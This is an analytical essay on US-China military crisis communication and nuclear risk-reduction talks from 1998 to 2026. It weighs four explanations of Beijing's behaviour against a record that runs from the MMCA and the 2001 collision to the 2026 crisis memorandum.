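| Basis of the relationship | The three communiqués and respect for core interests | "Fairness and reciprocity" |
| Taiwan | The most important issue, and a possible cause of conflict | No mention |
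| Main achievement | The political understanding itself | New boards of trade and investment |
| US-China nuclear arms control | No mention | No mention |

The last row is surprising because the agreement is named after a concept from nuclear strategy. Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received a very positive response, according to Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), but neither government's summary supports this. The two accounts together show that Trump accepted a phrase, but not that he accepted Wang's definition of it.

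The wording moved closer to Beijing's when Xi visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the new basis of the relationship as "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The addition of "respect" matters to Beijing because Wang's bottom line is largely a list of things to respect. The title of the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), omits the word. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. American officials had wanted such a measure for years, and Beijing agreed to it once Washington had adopted Beijing's description of the relationship.

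Analysts disagree about what the formula is for. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues that Washington wanted economic calm while Beijing wanted American caution over Taiwan. She thinks the vagueness was useful to both because Trump could advertise sales of aircraft and farm goods, and Xi could tell his officials that an American president had endorsed his framework.

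Nye reads the formula more harshly in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. He compares it with earlier Chinese labels for the relationship, such as the "constructive strategic partnership" of 1997 and the "new type of major-country relations" that Xi proposed in 2013. He considers the new label a downgrade because it puts stability ahead of partnership and cooperation. He also calls it a way to assign blame, since Beijing can now describe any future tariff or arms sale as a broken American promise.

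Nye's first point is doubtful, because cooperation comes first in Wang's definition and the 2013 label did not mention partnership either. His second point is more convincing. Shen Yi has already made the argument Nye expects, that Washington cannot talk about stability while it sends "wrong signals" on Taiwan. But Beijing did not need a new formula to blame Washington, because Lin had put all the responsibility on Washington in 2024 without one.

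Other Chinese commentary suggests a more practical motive. Wu Xinbo, who directs Fudan's Center for American Studies, said the formula could win China "time and space for our development". He contrasted it with Cold War stability, which he called negative because it depended on each side frightening the other. His account is nearly the opposite of the view that China finds danger useful, although he was speaking in an interview meant to praise the summit. He also said that, in return, China wanted Washington to stop arms sales to Taiwan and clearly oppose Taiwan independence.

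The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* is more hopeful. It calls the agreement promising, partly because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has stressed the need for better military communication, but expects Beijing to wait and see whether the United States acts on its words. Hegseth repeated the formula at the Shangri-La Dialogue two weeks after the summit. Zhou Bo, the retired PLA senior colonel, took this as the first time the United States had recognized China as a peer.

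### The American reply

American officials regard the patrols and reconnaissance flights as lawful and see no reason to give them up in exchange for talks about safety. Allies also depend on these operations. Japan and the Philippines host American forces because they expect those forces to be nearby in a crisis, and a withdrawal meant to calm Beijing would alarm both governments.

Much the same applies to arms for Taiwan. Doshi argues in *Trump Shouldn't Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* that pausing the sales will embolden China and weaken deterrence. Taiwan Security Monitor calculates that about $6.9 billion of the $11 billion package in December 2025 was for asymmetric weapons, which are meant to help a smaller force resist a larger one. This gives some support to the claim that the sales are defensive, but Beijing still objects to them because it considers Taiwan part of China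 and believes Washington has no right to arm it.

The American argument most relevant to risk reduction is that safety talks matter most when relations are bad. Friendly countries have little need for rules to stop their pilots from colliding. If Washington had to settle the Taiwan dispute on Beijing's terms before talking about accidents, the talks would start only after the most likely cause of a war had been removed.

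Statements by two of the Chinese scholars quoted above support this argument. Shen Yi described Cold War stability as a set of basic mechanisms for avoiding nuclear war that Washington and Moscow kept up "even amid extreme confrontation". Liu Chong wrote that partners, competitors and adversaries can all build a shared way of analyzing nuclear risk. Neither was criticizing his government. But the Soviet Union discussed nuclear danger with Washington while the two were arming opposite sides in wars around the world, so bad relations alone are not a sufficient reason for China to refuse.

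Beijing can reply that Washington was not arming a territory Moscow claimed as its own. Jingdong Yuan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute writes in his introduction to Liu Chong's article that China wants a broader political setting before it will hold meaningful nuclear talks. He attributes many of the interruptions to talks to a Chinese belief that Washington disregards China's fundamental interests. That belief may well be sincere, but it leaves Washington no way to reduce the danger in the meantime except political concessions.

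### Principle or bargaining tool

Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949 and has objected to American arms sales for decades, both when it was weak and when it was strong. It would probably hold this position even if doing so gained it nothing in negotiations. But the position alone does not explain which talks Beijing stops, or when.

China's linkage of talks to US conduct does not appear to be purely a matter of principle, because the largest arms sale did not bring the strongest refusal. China suspended talks in 2024 after US arms sales worth about $1 billion. The package of December 2025 was more than ten times as large. China responded with military drills around Taiwan, but five months later Xi welcomed Trump to Beijing.

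Beijing has instead put pressure on Washington over arms sales that are still awaiting a decision. A second package, worth about $14 billion, was waiting for Trump's approval when he met Xi in May. That month, the Financial Times' *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package* reported that China would not approve a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, until Trump had made a decision on the package. In September, The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026) reported that China intended to call off Xi's trip to Washington if Trump approved new sales first. AsiaOne's sources said that China was also offering to help put pressure on Iran in return for concessions on Taiwan. All three reports rely on unnamed sources, but they describe similar bargaining.

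Trump has also bargained over the sales. He discussed them with Xi, despite the Six Assurances, and called the second package "a very good negotiating chip". *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, a German Marshall Fund paper by Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk, says that the package was still on hold in early November and that China takes the delay as proof that it has a say in the timing of American sales. The administration says that it needs the munitions for the war with Iran. Either way, Beijing has little reason to think that linkage has failed.

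Linkage did not get Beijing everything it asked for. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Xi urged the United States in September to keep to "the correct position of opposing 'Taiwan independence'". Washington has long said that it does not support independence, which is a weaker commitment than opposing it. Glaser and Munk write that Trump did not adopt Xi's wording.

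China's dealings with the Philippines also suggest that Beijing can put safety ahead of sovereignty when it chooses. At the press conference where Lin Jian announced the 2024 suspension, a reporter asked about a new direct line between the offices of the Chinese and Philippine leaders, meant to keep confrontations in the South China Sea under control. Lin did not confirm the line, but he said the two governments had talked about improving their maritime communication and would continue to do so. Beijing did not require Manila to give up its claims in that sea before discussing how to avoid a clash. But the Philippines is much weaker than the United States, and better communication with Manila does not help American forces stay in the region.

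Beijing's handling of the crisis memorandum may show how firmly it ties safety measures with Washington to Taiwan. Glaser and Munk expect that the longer the $14 billion package stays on hold, the angrier Beijing will be when Trump releases it. If the PLA goes ahead with the memorandum after such a sale, that will show Beijing can keep a safety measure it wants separate from Taiwan.

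## The view that lower risk is a shared interest

In his Brookings essay, the Tsinghua nuclear specialist Li Bin calls an accidental nuclear launch a common threat to every nuclear power. He therefore sees a shared interest in keeping cyberattacks away from nuclear command systems, and says China and the United States have already had constructive talks about it. Participants in the July 2025 Track 2 meeting made similar proposals, which Peach says included launch notifications and talks on managing incidents at sea and in space.

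If these experts are right, China refuses talks more because of the terms offered and past disappointments than because of any liking for danger. Li thinks the Chinese have more reason than the Americans to complain about obstacles to nuclear dialogue, and supports this with a history that begins in the laboratories.

### American visitors at Lop Nur

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He went as a private citizen. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Agnew's hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home. They also asked for American help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The US Energy Department refused, citing the Nuclear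 Nonproliferation Treaty. Better locks on Chinese warheads would have made both countries safer, so this is a clear case of the United States turning down a Chinese request for help in reducing risk.

Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes another visit to Lop Nur in June 1990. The Chinese knew that only two of the five Americans were weapons scientists. The other three had ties to American intelligence analysis. In February 1994, Chinese weapons officials toured three American laboratories and asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return, but the Energy Department refused. Li remembers this as a broken promise, but Hecker doesn't mention a promise.

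China's scientists wanted more than safety from these contacts. Hecker came to believe they mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and did research. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons academy, told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related tasks. The academy was more interested in basic science. It has also worked with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s, and Hecker found that those exchanges mostly covered weapons-relevant science and rarely security. China's openness in these years is therefore good evidence that it would cooperate when it had something to learn, but weaker evidence that it put a high value on reducing risk.

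### The Cox Report

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces the regular program of exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories to a State Department request in July 1994. Hecker had hoped for broad scientific cooperation, but Washington limited the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. The program's most important event was a demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of equipment for guarding and tracking those materials.

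In 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information on the most advanced American warheads. A group of Stanford scholars found factual errors and a number of unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. It also saw potential value in contacts between the laboratories. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, an American defense of the exchanges, states that elaborate controls had been in place from the start.

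Accounts differ on who ended the program. Yao Yunzhu, the retired PLA major general, writes in *Taking Stock* (2020), a collection edited by Roberts, that the American side halted it. Hecker writes that Congress and government agencies strongly discouraged contact, but that the Chinese government cut it off. His account has some credibility because he blames the Cox Report for the breakdown and has no obvious reason to shift responsibility to Beijing.

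Both sides later tried to revive the exchanges. Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". The Obama administration did not put the words in writing either. Li names the same obstacle, so accounts from both countries agree.

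Hu told Hecker that the wording mattered because many people in China had believed the Cox Report, and even friends and relatives of Chinese weapons scientists thought the scientists had relied on stolen designs. The scientists on both sides wanted to resume work, but Qian would not do so without the letter, and Washington would not provide it. Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes continued. Before the 2008 Olympics, for example, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material.

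### Twenty-two meetings

Li lists two more American obstacles. After taking office in 2001, the George W. Bush administration asked to take strategic stability off the agenda of a series of arms control conferences. It was a topic again at a later session, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies described in *Eighth US China Conference* (2016). In 2018, the United States sanctioned the PLA's Equipment Development Department, and the Chinese side cited the sanctions when it postponed that year's nuclear dialogue in Beijing.

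That dialogue was one half of the Track 1.5 series, which cost the Pentagon about $5 million. Experts and officials met 22 times from 2004 to 2019, half the time in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Officers from the force that operates China's nuclear missiles first came in 2009 as back-row observers and later gave presentations. Hu briefed the Americans on the modernization of China's arsenal. Yao thinks the meetings also led the Americans to stop questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was genuine, though they still doubted that it would hold in an extreme situation.

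The meetings had less success with the danger that most worried the Americans, which was that a war over Taiwan might turn nuclear. Roberts recalls that in the early years Chinese participants were reluctant to discuss how this could happen. They assumed that Washington would have to decide whether to escalate, and that it would not because Chinese retaliation was certain.

The Pentagon ended its support in 2019 and formally closed the series in early 2020. According to Yao, the Americans complained that the Chinese organizers had been slow to agree to new meetings since 2017, that fewer senior people came, and that China's growing and secretive arsenal called for official talks, which had never happened. Pacific Forum (2024), which helped organize the series, confirms that one of the main purposes of the meetings was to prepare for official talks. Yao adds that Chinese participants had trouble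 getting visas and that some were harassed at American airports.

The Americans had grounds for frustration. The two defense ministries had held one official seminar on nuclear issues, at the Pentagon in April 2008, and China postponed the next one over an arms sale to Taiwan. McKeon and Melamed write in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that several administrations had tried to engage China on nuclear issues, mostly without success. Li's history leaves out most of this. But ending the unofficial talks did not produce official ones, and Washington gave up an inexpensive channel just as China's arsenal began to grow quickly.

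### The no-first-use treaty

China has made proposals of its own. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), an American study, argues that China does not avoid responsibility for reducing risk and has long supported forms of arms control that are popular internationally but unacceptable to the United States.

China's most important proposal is a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. China sent a draft to the United States, Russia, Britain and France in January 1994. It raised the idea again in July 2024 and said a joint political statement would also be acceptable. The white paper from China's State Council Information Office lists some smaller successes, including a no-first-use pledge that China and Russia exchanged in 1994 and a June 1998 declaration by China and the United States that they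 would not aim their nuclear weapons at each other.

A no-first-use treaty would reduce the fear of a first strike if its signatories believed each other. American officials object that nobody can verify the promise. Inspectors can count missiles but cannot establish what a leader would order in a losing war. The 1998 declaration has the same weakness, since a crew can retarget a missile quickly and without outsiders noticing.

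A country can make a no-first-use pledge more believable by organizing its forces so that a first strike would be difficult, such as by storing warheads away from missiles. China has mostly done this. But during the Track 1.5 talks, Americans complained that Beijing had given few details of how its pledge affected operations and had left it open to interpretation. China is now preparing to be able to launch some missiles on warning of an attack, which would make the pledge harder for outsiders to judge.

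Washington also has to consider its allies. Yao writes that the Obama administration decided not to declare that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, partly because allies strongly opposed this. A no-first-use treaty would go further. It would rule out an American nuclear response to a conventional attack on Japan, for example, but would not limit China's large conventional forces.

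Tong Zhao, as quoted by UTS, thinks Beijing promotes no first use to get the United States to commit to mutual vulnerability. The treaty would then be a way to secure China's ability to retaliate as well as a safety measure. China can sincerely want both, but Americans who reject mutual vulnerability are unlikely to accept the treaty in this form.

### Wu Riqiang's proposal

Wu Riqiang, who traced China's suspicion of arms control to its years of weakness, thinks China should now outgrow that suspicion. In his Lawfare essay, he proposes "nuclear learning", in which China would revise its beliefs by studying its own and others' experience, including the Cold War and the war in Ukraine. China would stop seeing arms control mainly as a way for stronger powers to hold it back, and start seeing reassurance as a way to prevent wars and arms races that neither side wants.

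Wu expects dialogue to bring this about slowly and indirectly. Experts who meet foreign counterparts bring ideas home, train younger scholars and help both sides avoid worst-case assumptions. He thinks the Track 1.5 meetings also gave officers of China's missile force some of the knowledge and confidence they would need for official talks. He regrets that the Pentagon stopped paying for the Track 1.5 meetings.

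Each government would have to make difficult changes first. Wu asks Washington to restrain its offensive weapons and missile defenses, accept mutual vulnerability and help China feel confident that it could retaliate. He also wants Washington to stop trying to shame China into negotiations, which the first Trump administration tried without result in 2020. Beijing would have to question beliefs it has held for decades and put more weight on reducing risk. The two sides would then work out arrangements to ease China's fears about its arsenal and American fears about a crisis.

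Wu thinks Chinese strategists will not change their minds until they trust their forces to survive a first strike. The United States would therefore have to give up something substantial first, in return for a change of outlook that might take years. American officials cite China's buildup as a reason to do the opposite, and Wu acknowledges that opinion in Washington is moving away from restraint.

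Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, suggests starting with easier steps that each government could take alone. Washington could restate its commitment to a peaceful settlement over Taiwan, and Beijing could show that it is willing to use military channels. She expects the stronger side would usually have to move first. She adds that Washington could refrain from expanding regional missile defense as a gesture of reassurance. One of the easier American steps she proposes is to make surveillance flights more routine and therefore more predictable. Beijing wants the flights to stop, so it might not find this reassuring.

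Wu also makes his case to Chinese readers. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, the Chinese-language study in which he expected China to find some form of arms control hard to avoid, he urges Beijing to learn from the regular dialogue and openness between Washington and Moscow. This is better evidence of a real debate in China than an argument written for an American website.

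Tong Zhao (2020) appeals more directly to China's self-interest. China was never a party to the treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, and it built many such missiles itself. The United States left the treaty in 2019, partly for that reason, and was then free to deploy similar missiles in Asia. Zhao argues that this left China with a much larger security problem, and that taking part in arms control could help prevent such problems. The white paper's complaints about American missiles in the region support his point, although Beijing does not draw that conclusion.

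### Chinese specialists in crisis management

Some Chinese experts work on a more immediate problem, how to stop a confrontation from becoming a war. Retired PLA officers, former officials and scholars have simulated crises with American counterparts for more than 15 years. A Beijing foundation with links to the PLA leads the Chinese side. Michael Swaine has led the American side with Iain Johnston of Harvard. Swaine drew on these exercises for *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a Quincy Institute manual for American officials.

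The Chinese and American participants have agreed on guidelines that leaders should keep direct channels open, reply promptly when the other side makes contact, pursue limited aims, escalate slowly and avoid ultimatums. Officials have discussed many of these points in a working group on crisis communication, but the two governments have not endorsed them.

According to Swaine, the main obstacle is a disagreement about what the talks should cover. American officials want procedures for containing a crisis once it begins. Chinese officials want to start with prevention, which to them means discussing the American policies they think cause crises. The white paper also puts prevention first. Swaine proposes two levels of talks, one for policy disputes and another for practical procedures, so that neither has to wait for the other. Beijing would have to agree to separate the two, which it has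 usually resisted.

In the simulations, Chinese players suggested three principles: neither side should benefit at the other's expense, each should give full notice before acting, and nobody should change the situation on the ground over the long term. The call for full notice is nearly the opposite of the PLA textbook's advice to keep an opponent guessing. Swaine acknowledges that some Americans may see the principles as self-serving, but he thinks they could encourage restraint.

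The players in these exercises would not make the decisions in a real crisis. Swaine writes that Xi would make all the key choices in a serious one, and that PLA attitudes to crisis management can favor less restraint than the foreign ministry does. The exercises show that experienced Chinese specialists can agree with Americans on sensible rules, but they are much weaker evidence about whether Xi would follow those rules.

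### More willing to talk, or more able to refuse

In his 2020 memo for Brookings, Rush Doshi expected China's growing strength to make risk reduction more attractive to Beijing. When the PLA was weak, he reasoned, it had cause to worry that close contact would reveal its weaknesses, but this matters less now that it is a peer of the American military. Its forces also used to stay near home, where rules for encounters mainly protected American crews. Now that Chinese ships operate in many parts of the world and can be far from help, a rule against cutting across another ship's bow protects their sailors too. Doshi also thought Xi's firmer control of the PLA might make him more comfortable letting officers take part in crisis talks.

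Doshi recommended more routine contact outside Asia first, so that the two militaries could learn each other's procedures where less was at stake. But Beijing could welcome safe encounters in the Indian Ocean and still want American pilots to feel unsafe near Hainan. Doshi also saw encouraging signs that Beijing would stop making military ties depend on politics. China later suspended several military channels and, in 2024, the nuclear consultations.

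Freeman also notes that rough equality in nuclear weapons, which China and the United States do not have, made it easier for Washington and Moscow to accept limits during the Cold War. The fright of the Cuban missile crisis, which she also mentions, may have mattered more than equality for communication. The two governments set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. China may not agree to limit its arsenal without equality, but the Soviet example gives Beijing little reason to wait for equality before improving a hotline.

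China's history does not show that strength makes it more willing to talk. It let Americans into its test site when its arsenal was small and its laboratories were primitive, and its interest in the Track 1.5 talks declined as its forces improved. Its greater strength may not have caused the decline, because relations with Washington were also getting worse in those later years and China had less left to learn. Still, the incentives Doshi describes have so far not outweighed the political disputes.

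China's greater power has had a clearer effect on the terms it can demand. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, finds that Beijing now presents itself as a country that shapes the rules, and that it accepts openness and risk reduction selectively. For instance, it has agreed to exchange launch notices with Russia but not with the United States.

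## Which view fits the record of military talks and encounters

The Chinese and American militaries signed their first agreement on safety at sea in 1998. The talks, refusals and near misses since then provide a test of the four views.

If Beijing finds danger useful, it should resist anything that makes American operations near its coast safer, whether relations are good or bad. If weakness makes it cautious, it should have become more open as the PLA grew stronger. If sovereignty comes first, talks should stop after disputes over Taiwan and resume once Beijing is at least partly satisfied. If both governments want to reduce risk, channels should last as long as both honor them and work best when war seems possible.

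### From the MMCA to the 2001 collision

The MMCA followed several tense years. Campbell recalls in Foreign Affairs that in October 1994 a Chinese submarine and fighter jets came dangerously close to ships accompanying the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk in the Yellow Sea. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996, China fired into the waters around the island and Washington sent two carriers, a response Beijing found humiliating. The two militaries signed the MMCA in January 1998, and three months later their governments announced a telephone line between the two presidents.

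The MMCA is mainly a commitment to meet, usually once a year. Because Chinese officers kept using the meetings to protest the American presence, the two governments set up a separate dialogue for policy disputes in 2005. The two sides still quarreled over the agenda for a session in December 2020, and Chinese officers failed to appear, according to the International Crisis Group. The American commander in the Pacific said this showed that China did not honor its agreements, but a Chinese analyst told the Crisis Group that Washington had refused every Chinese request beforehand.

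The presidential hotline worked at first. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton used it to ask Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. A year later, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Jiang took a week to accept Clinton's call, and Beijing suspended military contacts.

Neither president used the hotline after the collision near Hainan in April 2001. Chinese officials left most of the American embassy's calls unanswered for 12 hours, and those who did answer gave no information. Both governments also made public statements before talking to each other. The American Pacific Command issued the first statement before officials knew all the facts, which a Chinese scholar thinks ruined any chance of quiet diplomacy. China publicly demanded an apology at about the time of the first meeting. The two governments reached a settlement partly because neither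 insisted on establishing who had caused the collision. China returned the American plane three months later.

China's behavior in 2001 could reflect a wish to frighten American pilots or anger about a violation of its sovereignty. Its silence for the first 12 hours could also mean that Chinese leaders had not yet decided what to say.

### The telephone link and the 2014 memoranda

According to Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), American defense officials proposed a line between the two defense ministries in the early 2000s, and China agreed in February 2008. The year before, China had destroyed a satellite in a weapons test and refused to let American warships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm.

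The resulting Defense Telephone Link works more like an appointment system than an emergency hotline. The caller has to request a call at least 48 hours ahead, and the other side has 24 hours to respond. Officials have found it useful for scheduled conversations. The Pentagon reported two high-level calls in 2017, three in 2018, six in 2019 and seven in 2020.

Two memoranda followed in November 2014, when Xi and President Barack Obama met in Beijing. In the first, the two militaries agreed to notify each other of major activities. The second sets rules of behavior for encounters at sea, and a 2015 annex extends them to the air. Under the rules, which mostly restate international conventions, crews should communicate, keep a safe distance and avoid reckless maneuvers or simulated attacks.

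The rules are not binding, and under them a "safe distance" depends on visibility, traffic and other circumstances. Military aircraft are to follow the standard international procedures only when these are "compatible with mission requirements". Experts from both countries also told the Crisis Group that the rules do not cover encounters inside a territorial sea. The near collision at Gaven Reef in 2018 happened within 12 nautical miles of a rock that China has built up. It is unclear whether the rules covered it, because China and the United States disagree about where China has a territorial sea.

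Rules with such gaps roughly fit the seat-belt theory, because Beijing gets credit for signing while American captains remain nervous in the waters that matter most. However, the exception for mission requirements gives American pilots as much freedom as Chinese pilots, and there is no evidence that China insisted on it.

These agreements also partly support the argument from weakness, since the PLA was much stronger in 2014 than in 1998. But defense visits and exchanges peaked at 41 in 2014 and fell below 20 a year during Trump's first term, while the PLA kept growing. Part of the decline came from Washington, where critics complained that Chinese officers recited talking points and were too junior.

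### The breakdowns of 2022 and 2023

The two defense chiefs did not speak between August 2020 and April 2022, partly because of a dispute about rank. Austin wanted to talk to General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA. Beijing had offered Defense Minister Wei Fenghe, who ranked lower and was outside the chain of command, and it took the American request as disrespectful. None of the four views would have predicted a long silence over protocol.

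In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China's foreign ministry responded by canceling talks between regional commanders, the annual defense policy talks and the MMCA meetings. Austin and Milley tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and failed. This episode fits the sovereignty view more closely than any other in the record, because Beijing cut the channels over Taiwan and said so. It also counts strongly against the shared-interest view, because Beijing cut them while the PLA was holding large exercises around the island and an accident was more likely than usual.

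Beijing's refusal to take Austin's call after the balloon incident of February 2023 fits the sovereignty view less well. The Americans had understood that the telephone link was meant for this sort of event. The Chinese defense ministry said it refused because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. But the balloon was Chinese and had crossed American territory, so any sovereignty at issue was mainly that of the United States. Resentment at the shooting down, or embarrassment, explains the refusal better than the sovereignty view does.

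Some of the silence had nothing to do with either event. In October 2023 Admiral John Aquilino, then the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told reporters that he had been asking to speak with two Chinese regional commanders for two and a half years. "I have yet to have one of those requests accepted," he said, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. His requests began more than a year before Pelosi's visit.

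### Counting intercepts

American counts of dangerous encounters with Chinese forces rose sharply between 2016 and 2023. The US Pacific Fleet reported 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters from 2016 to late 2018, about one every two months. A Pentagon official counted nine "concerning incidents" between aircraft from March to May 2020, or three a month. In October 2023 the Pentagon released images of Chinese intercepts and said there had been more than 180 risky ones since the autumn of 2021, which is seven or eight a month.

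The three counts are not directly comparable because the first includes ships and the others only aircraft. American officials also decided in each case what was unsafe, and the Crisis Group warns that vague rules let them call Chinese crews unprofessional for political reasons. Still, a change in definitions is unlikely to explain an increase this large. In one of the released videos, a Chinese fighter sped toward an American plane over the East China Sea, passing under its nose so that the American crew lost sight of it.

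American defense officials said in 2024 that such intercepts had become much less common after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. They did not publish the full data needed to show how large the drop was or how long it lasted.

If the intercepts did fall, it was more likely because Chinese commanders told their pilots to behave differently once relations improved than because the Americans flew less. SCSPI's counts of American flights over the South China Sea stayed about level. Such orders would partly confirm the seat-belt theory, because they would suggest Beijing can raise and lower the danger deliberately. But a government that relied on danger to keep the Americans away would have had little reason to lower it while the flights continued.

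### Talks resume, with exceptions

Biden and Xi also agreed in California to resume military talks. The Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), lists the contacts that followed in 2024. Defense policy talks took place in January, and an MMCA working group met in April. Austin spoke with the new Chinese defense minister by video that month and met him in Singapore in May. In September, the American commander in the Pacific finally spoke over the telephone link with the head of China's Southern Theater Command, who runs operations in the South China Sea.

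The Department of War describes these exchanges as dormant since 2020 or earlier. That makes the gap look longer than it was, because the Crisis Group recorded defense policy talks and an MMCA meeting in 2021.

Beijing suspended the nuclear consultations in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, but the military talks went on. In November, China's defense minister declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called the refusal the first breakdown in a year. China again blamed arms sales to Taiwan. Late in the year, the PLA also ignored a request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a call.

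Yet officers from the two militaries held their annual MMCA session that same November. Beijing seems to have closed the channel that attracts the most attention and kept open the one that deals with collisions. China loses little by canceling a minister's meeting, but a mistake at sea can kill Chinese sailors. The sovereignty view therefore explains the minister's refusal, and the shared-interest view explains why the officers still met. In August 2022, however, Beijing had cut off both channels.

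### The memorandum of 2026

Relations and military talks both improved in 2026. On September 20, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing better communication channels before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a September 26 bulletin, reported a pledge to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention.

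The U.S.-China working group on crisis communications met in Washington on November 2 and 3. The leading participants were Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's Office of International Military Cooperation. According to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides agreed on the importance of "practical communication measures" and discussed additional channels. The account describes the group as annual, but by China's count this was only its fourth meeting since 2020.

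On November 13, China's defense ministry gave its own account, which Global Times (2026) published. The ministry said the two sides had discussed how to carry out what their presidents had agreed and how to avoid miscalculation. It said it hoped the American side would "follow through". Neither account mentions the memorandum.

Two days later the Russian magazine Profile (2026) repeated a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were delaying the memorandum. Unnamed sources had told the newspaper that both sides were trying to reach agreement before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. The ministry could have been politely referring to this delay when it said it hoped Washington would follow through, though Chinese spokesmen often use that phrase. The leaders met in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a signing by early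 December.

If the report is right, Beijing is ready to sign and Washington is holding back, the reverse of their usual positions. But the evidence is a second-hand account of one newspaper's unnamed sources, who do not explain what the American officials disagree about.

The MMCA talks also went smoothly. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reported that the two sides met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, reviewed how well they had followed the 2014 rules and discussed topics for 2027. The short Chinese announcement contains no complaint about American forces, whereas after the December 2021 session a Chinese spokesman called American activities the "root cause" of the safety problem. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) quotes a Chinese military expert who says regular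 dialogue can reduce friction.

The political relationship had changed after Trump accepted Beijing's formula for it and held back arms for Taiwan, but American ships and planes had not left. China kept up its military pressure even as the talks improved. The working group met at about the time of China's large unannounced naval deployment in early November.

### Events against predictions

The table compares the main events with those expected under each view. The entries are judgments, and several could reasonably be different.

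| Event | Danger restrains Washington | Weakness breeds caution | Sovereignty and US conduct come first | Lower risk is a shared interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCA signed, 1998 | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Calls unanswered after the collision, 2001 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Telephone link, 2008, and memoranda, 2014 | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| Calls calm Chinese fears of an attack, 2020 | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
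| Talks canceled after Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Call refused after the balloon incident, 2023 | No | No | Partly | No |
| Risky intercepts rise from 2021, then fall after November 2023 | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Minister refuses to meet Austin, but MMCA session goes ahead, 2024 | No | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Memorandum pledged and talks held, 2026 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

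The sovereignty view fits the record best, with only one clear failure. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese officers took American calls even though relations were very bad and Washington had just rejected China's claims to resources across the South China Sea. Several of the view's successes are weak evidence for it, however, because "US conduct" covers arms sales, sanctions, a congressional visit and the shooting down of a balloon, and in most years Washington does something that Beijing could cite.

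A narrower version of this view, which is easier to test, holds that Beijing stops talks to show displeasure and resumes them when it wants better relations. The Department of War reaches a similar conclusion, that China treats military contacts as a tool "to punish or reward" the United States. This version explains the timing of talks better than Taiwan alone does. Talks with the PLA resumed in 2024 despite continued US arms sales to Taiwan, and the talks went on after the much larger arms package of December 2025.

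The view that danger is useful fits the record worst, because China has repeatedly agreed to measures that make American operations a little safer. It does better at explaining the details of those measures, such as their vague rules. The argument from weakness has some support. Campbell recalls that Chinese officers feared agreements would lock in their inferior position, and Hu Bo of Peking University still sees the gap in strength as an obstacle to openness. But the argument explains little about the timing of contacts, which rose and fell several times while the PLA only grew stronger.

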